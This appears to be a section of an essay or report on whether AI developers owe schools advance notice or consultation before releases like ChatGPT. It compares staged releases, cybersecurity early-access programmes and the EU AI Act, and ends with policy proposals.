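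Some people doubted Anthropic's motives. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the announcement to GPT-2's, saying that Anthropic was promoting safety worries while giving access to only a few selected parties. The two announcements were similar in this way, and publicity for a powerful model can benefit its maker. But Glasswing's partners could use their early access to repair their own software, while GPT-2's research partners studied whether people might misuse the model.

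Organisations outside the project got a public warning later. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that on 27 August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an open letter saying that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that used AI. A few days later, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This would give defenders a head start on the dangerous abilities. OpenAI could hardly have held back ChatGPT's essay writing in the same way, because that ability is not separate from the model's others.

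### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI were even more restrictive with their findings on cryptography, the mathematics that secures messages and payments. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

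The public first heard from the government. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and officials coordinated their statements. An early warning can itself do harm if those who issue it have not agreed on what to say.

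The companies named no affected method and will not publish how or exactly when they found the weaknesses. They did give everyone a remedy, which is to switch to newer encryption standards based on different mathematics. They are bringing forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Critics worry about who has knowledge of the flaws. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes that knowledge as becoming private to two companies and the officials they consult. A foreign bank has to trust the advice without seeing the reasons for it. The companies can answer that publishing the details would help attackers before most organisations had switched, and that organisations don't need the details to apply the remedy.

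### Why defenders heard first

Each of these groups had a better start than schools had with ChatGPT.

| Case | First to hear | Head start | Help they received | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | About 50 friends and relatives of staff, and some trusted users | None for schools | None at launch | Only on their own networks and devices |
| AI Leap's app, 2026 | The ministry, school leaders and teachers | About five months for teachers | Training and a learning community | Yes, schools join voluntarily |
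| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | At least eight weeks for the first group | The model itself | They could decline to use it, but similar models would come anyway |
| Cryptography findings, 2026 | The US government | Undisclosed | Knowledge of the weaknesses | It was consulted on disclosure |

The harm that concerned Anthropic was concentrated and urgent, because a cyberattack hits a particular victim at a particular time. OpenAI counts cyberattacks among the severe risks it formally reviews, so AI companies have staff whose job is to look for such dangers. Homework losing its value is not one of those dangers, and researchers took years to measure it. But the problem for schools was urgent in one sense, because students could use ChatGPT on essays due the same week.

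The defenders were also few and easy to find. Anthropic could reach much of the world's software through a dozen organisations, and two of these partners, Amazon and Google, were also its investors. A dozen schools could not do the same for education, because a class in Leeds gains nothing when a teacher in Ohio redesigns an essay task. But education has some central bodies, such as exam boards, ministries and the companies that run learning platforms. In Estonia one ministry and one foundation could reach every upper-secondary school, so the number of schools matters less than whether somebody can represent them.

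Schools have the weakest remedy. A software company can fix a flaw and send out an update. Given a month's notice, a school could move an exam into a hall or have students write more in class, but it could not rewrite its courses. Estonia was still working on its rules after a year of support. Notice in 2022 would have given schools partial protection, which is still worth having.

Governments had an interest in cybersecurity, and the NSA already had experts to receive the companies' findings. Estonia's government took a similar interest in schools. OpenAI would have had no single office to notify in the United States, where states and thousands of districts run the schools. This is less of an obstacle in England, where Ofqual regulates the exams, or in any country with a national curriculum.

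Advance notice is also safer in education than in cybersecurity. Anthropic had to keep the details of the flaws secret because criminals could have used them. Students can't misuse a chatbot before its release, so a company warning schools has only its own plan to keep secret. It need not disclose even that plan in full, just as the companies' cryptography statement advises people what to do without explaining what the researchers found. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI could have advised universities, without describing ChatGPT, to hold their January exams in a supervised hall.

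## Do developers owe schools notice or consultation?

Some developers warned the people their products would affect, and others did not. The table below compares eight releases by how they were staged, who was told in advance and how far ahead, what help those people got, and whether they could refuse.

| Release | Stages | Who heard first | Head start | Help | Could they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
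| TI-81 calculator, 1990 | Teachers advised before launch | Teachers at a workshop | Long enough to change the design | Teacher training | Yes, by not buying |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Four sizes in nine months | Four research partners | None for schools | Detectors | No |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | None for the public | Friends, relatives and trusted users | None for schools | None at launch | Only on school networks and devices |
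| Turnitin's AI detector, 2023 | A "preview" for most customers at once | Universities | Less than a day to a few weeks | Advice on reading scores | Many could; Vanderbilt at first could not |
| Chrome's homework button, 2025 | A "test", on by default | Apparently nobody in education | None | None | Only in some supervised online exams |
| Gemini in Classroom, 2026 | Adults, then all ages | District administrators | Several weeks, but vague | An off switch | Yes, if they noticed |
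| AI Leap's app, 2026 | Teachers, 900 student testers, then everyone | Ministry, school leaders and teachers | About five months | Training | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Software companies and other defenders | At least eight weeks | The model itself | Only their own access |

A developer can stage a release carefully without notifying schools. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 more thoroughly than any other public release in the table, but did not tell any school about it.

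The cases differ most clearly in whether the developer needed something from the people affected. Texas Instruments needed teachers to recommend its calculators, Estonia's programme needed schools to join, and Anthropic needed software companies to repair their own code. In 2022 OpenAI needed nothing from schools. Turnitin fits this pattern less neatly, because universities paid for its service and some still got almost no warning of its AI detector. But it already had their contracts and could add the detector to a service they were using, as Google later did with Gemini.

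If this explanation is right, the developer of a free public chatbot has little commercial reason to warn schools. It will probably do so only if it accepts a duty or a government imposes one.

### The argument for a duty

Critics of the ChatGPT launch seldom spell out their argument, but it has roughly these steps.

1. OpenAI could foresee that students would hand in ChatGPT's writing as their own.
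2. Much of the cost would fall on schools and universities, which gained nothing from the decision.
3. Only OpenAI knew what the product could do and when it would come out.
4. Schools could not refuse it.
5. A company that foresees a cost to people who cannot avoid it, and can reduce that cost cheaply by warning them, ought to warn them.
6. Therefore OpenAI owed schools notice.

Many frameworks for ethical decisions begin by identifying everyone a choice will affect. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, argued early in 2023 that OpenAI seemed to have left out students and educators. She accepted that no organisation can predict every misuse, but said this one couldn't have surprised OpenAI. In her view, the company could have consulted educators and students first, or waited until it had a better way to identify and watermark AI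 text.

Raicu also suggested a simpler remedy: OpenAI could have opened its announcement by saying that it had optimised the model for dialogue, "not for accuracy or for good writing". This would hardly have deterred students who wanted a passable essay, but it would have given teachers useful information on the first day. When OpenAI later described its talks with educators as part of deploying models "in direct contact with affected communities", Raicu replied that the phrase needed a new definition.

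She is right that the misuse was foreseeable, since OpenAI's own rules for developers had banned academic dishonesty. But OpenAI did not foresee the scale, so its duty to warn schools was perhaps weak on 30 November and strong about a week later, when it knew how popular ChatGPT was.

Schools did gain something from ChatGPT, since many teachers were soon planning lessons with it. The argument that developers owed schools notice or consultation requires only that schools bore burdens they had no part in choosing. Anyone with an account could have asked GPT-3 for an essay in 2021, so OpenAI was not alone in knowing about the capability. But only OpenAI knew that a free, easy-to-use version would arrive in autumn 2022, and it could have shared that with little effort.

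Most of the disagreement is about the fifth step. A builder who is going to close a street warns the school on it, although the school has bought nothing from him. Companies constantly launch products that disrupt other people's work, and nobody expected a streaming service to write to cinemas first. But a cinema is a competitor, and losing customers is an ordinary risk of its business. A school doesn't compete with OpenAI, and universities and employers rely on the grades it awards. That seems enough to support a modest duty, but the fifth step concerns warnings that take little effort, so it can't support a demanding one.

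The case for consultation also depends on schools having known something that could have improved the release. Tan and Subramonyam's interviews are good evidence that they did, because teachers soon raised questions that OpenAI's documents mostly did not answer. Solaiman recommends involving experts in a field while the risk there is still low, so that their work is ready when stronger systems arrive. Teachers who had studied GPT-3's weak essays in 2020 would have had two years' practice when ChatGPT came out.

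Requiring schools' consent depends on the much more doubtful premise that schools may decide what people use outside school. If schools had vetoed ChatGPT, they would have denied it to nurses, programmers and pensioners as well. *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, a 2026 paper on AI agents for social good, argues that affected people should have a role in deciding whether a system should exist. This is reasonable for a system built for one community, which can decline it. A general-purpose chatbot affects nearly everybody, so a decision to forbid it belongs to a legislature. Schools could not refuse ChatGPT, which is a reason to warn them but does not justify giving them a veto.

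### The comparison with textbooks

*Generative AI and the future of education* (Giannini, 2023), a UNESCO paper, compared chatbots with textbooks. Giannini, who led UNESCO's education work, wrote that in most countries a new textbook needs far more time and many more authorisations to reach a classroom than an AI tool does. Reviewers usually check that a textbook is accurate, suits the students' age, uses sound teaching methods, and is culturally and socially suitable, including free of bias, whereas AI tools often had no review at all, she wrote. She wanted education ministries to check AI tools, because AI companies would have a conflict of interest, but conceded that textbook review bodies had taken a lot of time and money to build.

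The comparison works well for products that schools supply. A ministry that checks history textbooks has good reason to check a chatbot that appears beside the history homework in a school account, as Gemini did in August 2026. The comparison works less well for ChatGPT, because ministries don't vet the study guides students buy with their own money. Giannini was writing mainly about AI for formal use in schools.

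Her four criteria would also miss the main problem with homework, which is that chatbots can do it for students. A chatbot that is accurate, unbiased and polite to twelve-year-olds does their assignments even better. Unlike an approved textbook, a chatbot may also change within weeks, so a ministry could more sensibly review the terms on which a company supplies it, such as the default settings and the notice given of changes, than re-examine every version.

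### Whom developers consult now

Developers already consult outsiders, but mostly paying customers. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 official guidance documents with the practice of 130 people who work on AI. The documents mostly recommended giving affected people more power over decisions. Of the practitioners surveyed, 32 percent said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11 percent had involved any such people. Similarly, 28 percent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 percent had involved the public.

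Practitioners who expected to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. They mostly brought in outsiders to test prototypes, after the system's purpose was fixed. None of the ten practitioners the researchers interviewed had set that purpose with users or other affected people. One had warned managers of serious risks to a vulnerable group and learned that they would act if bad press hurt the company's numbers.

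The researchers recruited most of the survey's participants through a paid research platform, and few are likely to have worked on a leading chatbot. Still, the results match the pattern in the table of releases. A school whose students use a public website is in the same position as the affected non-users, whom developers rarely consult.

### Objections

| Objection | Premises |
|---|---|
| Developers have nobody to consult | No single body speaks for schools, and a company cannot ask all of them |
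| A warning helps rivals | Word that reaches schools will leak, and rivals will hurry |
| Another firm would have done it | A free chatbot was coming anyway, so schools would have had the same trouble |
| Only use shows what a system does | Nobody can consult usefully about effects that nobody can predict |
| A few weeks are worth little | Schools take years to adapt |
| Delay withholds benefits | Chatbots help some students and teachers, who lose that help while they wait |

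The lack of a single body to represent schools makes consultation harder, and consent harder still, because somebody would have to decide on the schools' behalf. It hardly affects notice, since one public announcement with a date reaches everybody. Consultation is also easier than this suggests. In May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's launch, UNESCO hosted more than 40 ministers at an online meeting about generative AI, according to UN Geneva's *UNESCO unveils new AI roadmap for classrooms* (2023). A company can also learn a lot from a small sample of teachers, as Texas Instruments did.

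The worry about rivals is more serious, because a public warning would have told them most of what they needed to know. That is a good reason to tell fewer people, but OpenAI could still have told a few exam boards in confidence. Exam boards keep question papers secret for months, so they are better than most organisations at confidentiality. They could have prepared advice and published it on the day of the launch.

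OpenAI's executives may well have been right that a rival was close. In that case schools would have had to cope with a chatbot in 2023 whatever OpenAI did, and it is unfair to blame the company for all of that. But OpenAI could still have warned them. Any developer can say that somebody else would have released the product, so if this excused one of them it would excuse them all, and schools would never hear in advance. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that firms do too little to prepare because many people each gain a little from preparation, while the burden falls on the few firms that slow down or spend money on it. If several developers promised to notify the same bodies on the same terms, none of them would be at a disadvantage. The likelihood of a rival release does count heavily against requiring schools' consent, because schools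 that refused one chatbot would soon have faced another.

Good evidence supports OpenAI's case for learning from public use, which can expose faults quickly. Solaiman notes that Meta withdrew the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days because people pointed out risks such as disinformation.

However, students are unlikely to complain when a chatbot writes them a competent essay, and a few dozen schools with early access could have shown OpenAI some of what it needed to learn. The objection is a reason to keep consulting after a release, but it does not weaken the case for notice.

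Notice need not delay a chatbot's benefits. If a company decides in October to launch in November, it can tell exam boards in October. When notice does postpone a launch, people go without those benefits in the meantime, and the loss grows quickly with longer consultation.

How much students lose by waiting depends on how they would have used the chatbot. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) concludes that students learn more when they engage constructively with AI and use it to add to their own understanding, and can learn less when they accept its answers uncritically. Students who waited a few weeks for a chatbot, and then had a teacher who could explain how to use it, may have lost nothing.

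*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to prefer warning people over restricting the product. Blocking a capability usually blocks its good uses too, but if society adapts to it, people can keep those uses. For example, a university that moved an exam into a hall would not have affected people who used ChatGPT for other writing.

### Would a warning have come in time?

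In cybersecurity, a few weeks of early access can matter a great deal. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a release as a game in which an AI company moves first, and a defender and an attacker then respond. A new model speeds up the attacker more, because the defender has to build and test a repair while the attacker only has to turn a flaw into a weapon. Giving the defender the model first offsets this advantage. Doing so was the company's own best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the simulated cases, although the estimates behind the simulations came from language models acting as a panel of experts.

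Schools lag behind their students even more than software defenders lag behind attackers. A student can paste a question into a chatbot in a minute, while a department may need a year to redesign a course. Three launches show how much of that gap OpenAI could have closed.

The first possibility is eight weeks' notice to schools. For a launch on 30 November 2022, OpenAI would have had to write to them by 5 October, but it told its staff to prepare the launch only on about 17 November. Eight weeks from that date would have moved the launch to 12 January 2023. The second possibility is a release on 1 July 2023, seven months later than the real one. The third is a launch on the real date with a detector included, either the classifier that OpenAI published in January 2023 or Aaronson's watermark.

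| Alternative | What it could have changed | What it could not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks' warning | Rules for end-of-term essays; where students sat some December and January exams | Courses, national exams, use at home |
| Release on 1 July 2023 | All coursework and exams in the 2022–23 northern school year | The stronger model that would have come with it; a rival's earlier launch |
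| Launch with the classifier | Almost nothing for the better | Most AI essays would still have passed, and honest students would have faced accusations sooner |
| Launch with the watermark | Long essays that students copied without changes | Short answers, mathematics, reworded text, learning lost through permitted use |

With eight weeks' notice, some universities could have moved their January exams back into exam halls. This takes rooms and invigilators, but universities had moved exams out of halls within weeks in spring 2020. Teachers could also have tried their assignments on GPT-3.5, which programmers were already using, and collected a piece of writing done in class to compare with later homework.

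Many schools would probably have done nothing with advance notice. UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities in May 2023 and found that fewer than a tenth had a policy or formal guidance on AI (Giannini, *Is it fair that a new textbook requires far more approval*, 2023). Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. Knowing about a problem is not enough if nobody is responsible for acting on it. By contrast, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned ChatGPT's answers by 5 December 2022, five days after the launch, because too many were wrong. It could act quickly because its administrators set one rule for the whole site.

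Delaying ChatGPT's release until July 2023 would have spared schools for a whole school year, but only if no other developer had launched a chatbot first. Without an announcement, teachers could not have used the extra months to prepare, and would have returned from their holidays to find ChatGPT already released. They would also have lost the classroom trials of spring 2023.

The watermark is the only one of these measures that could have helped a school without advance notice, provided OpenAI had let schools check for it. Solaiman notes that developers can add safeguards long after a release, but that safeguards work best when they are released with the system.

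So the objection about time holds for courses and curricula but not for exams and individual essays. It also depends on the assumption that a developer can warn schools only about a particular launch. In 2020, after seeing GPT-3 write fluent text, OpenAI could have told exam boards that cheap systems would probably write passing essays within a few years, without naming a product or a date. The forecast might have been wrong, but exam boards plan years ahead and need forecasts more than launch dates.

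### What the law requires

European law deals mostly with AI that judges students, not AI that students use. The EU AI Act lists four "high-risk" uses in education: deciding on admission, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and watching for prohibited behaviour during tests. The companies that provide such systems, and the institutions that use them, will have extra duties. An amending law has postponed these from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

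The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk. The table also includes the duty to inform people under Article 26 of the Act.

| Situation | High-risk? | Who must inform whom |
|---|---|---|
| A university uses AI to mark exams that count towards a degree | Yes | The university must tell the students |
| AI software watches students during an online exam | Yes | The university must probably tell the students |
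| A teacher runs finished homework through a plagiarism checker | No | Nobody, under these rules |
| A student chooses to learn with a chatbot at home | No | Nobody, under these rules |

An AI-text detector that a university runs on finished essays would seem to escape too, although such detectors have led to false accusations.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on what its developer intends it for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguishes this intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a company presents its chatbot as good for almost anything, the law may treat it as high-risk unless the company clearly and consistently rules out uses such as marking exams. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. But writing a student's essay is not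 on the high-risk list, so a chatbot would not become high-risk just because its maker expected students to use it that way. The guidelines are a draft under consultation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The closest thing to a duty of notice falls on employers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them at work, so a school would have to tell its teachers before using AI software to rate them. The EU AI Act's *Recital 92* adds that employers' existing duties to inform or consult workers still apply. Neither requires a chatbot's developer to warn schools, and the duty to mark AI-generated text helps schools only after a chatbot is released.

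American districts can obtain stronger protection by contract, as the teachers' union rider that Microsoft accepted shows, but only for products they buy.

### Proposals

Developers could brief exam boards and education ministries before a major release. Mengesha describes how the United States assigns each sector of critical infrastructure an agency that brings owners and operators together through permanent channels. An education version would need one named office in each country and a promise by the main developers to use it. A one-page notice could give the tasks the system can do, who will have access, the price, the approximate release date and a contact.

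Mengesha also proposes a public registry in which companies and public bodies record in advance what they would do in particular situations. He has large emergencies in mind, but an exam board could also record that it would require some supervised writing if free software could write a passing coursework essay, so that it had a plan ready when notice came. To get companies to take part, governments could make it a condition of selling to schools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found little concrete evidence on whether most measures to make society more resilient to AI are effective, so one country should try the scheme before others copy it.

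*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a related rule, under which companies would notify the government before training a very large model. That rule probably would not have covered ChatGPT, because the important changes were the text box and the price. A rule meant to protect schools would have to cover changes in access as well as new models.

Developers would find it hard to time releases around the school year, because calendars differ between countries. The Australian school year ends in December, so ChatGPT's November launch gave teachers there a long summer holiday to prepare, but a July release would have come in the middle of their year. Developers also release new models too often to hold them all for the holidays. Timing is easier for school accounts, because the company knows which country each account is in. Google could announce changes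 to student accounts in spring and make them only between school years.

Keeping new features off by default in school accounts is the easiest proposal to justify. It lets schools give or withhold consent for their own accounts, which is properly their decision, and the developer loses little except users who had not chosen the feature. Each feature needs its own switch so that schools don't have to accept AI to keep a search engine. The proposal does not address chatbots on students' phones.

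Finally, developers and researchers could agree on studies before a launch. Solaiman notes that testing may not reveal a system's effects before release, and that it may be hard afterwards to trace effects to one system. Baseline data collected before the launch would make tracing them easier. The agreement should settle who pays, what the researchers will measure and when they will publish. One of Kallina and colleagues' interviewees described pressure to "get the answers that we want", so the developer should have no say over the findings. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds in its GPT-2 partnerships, and safety concerns would rarely arise in a study of homework.
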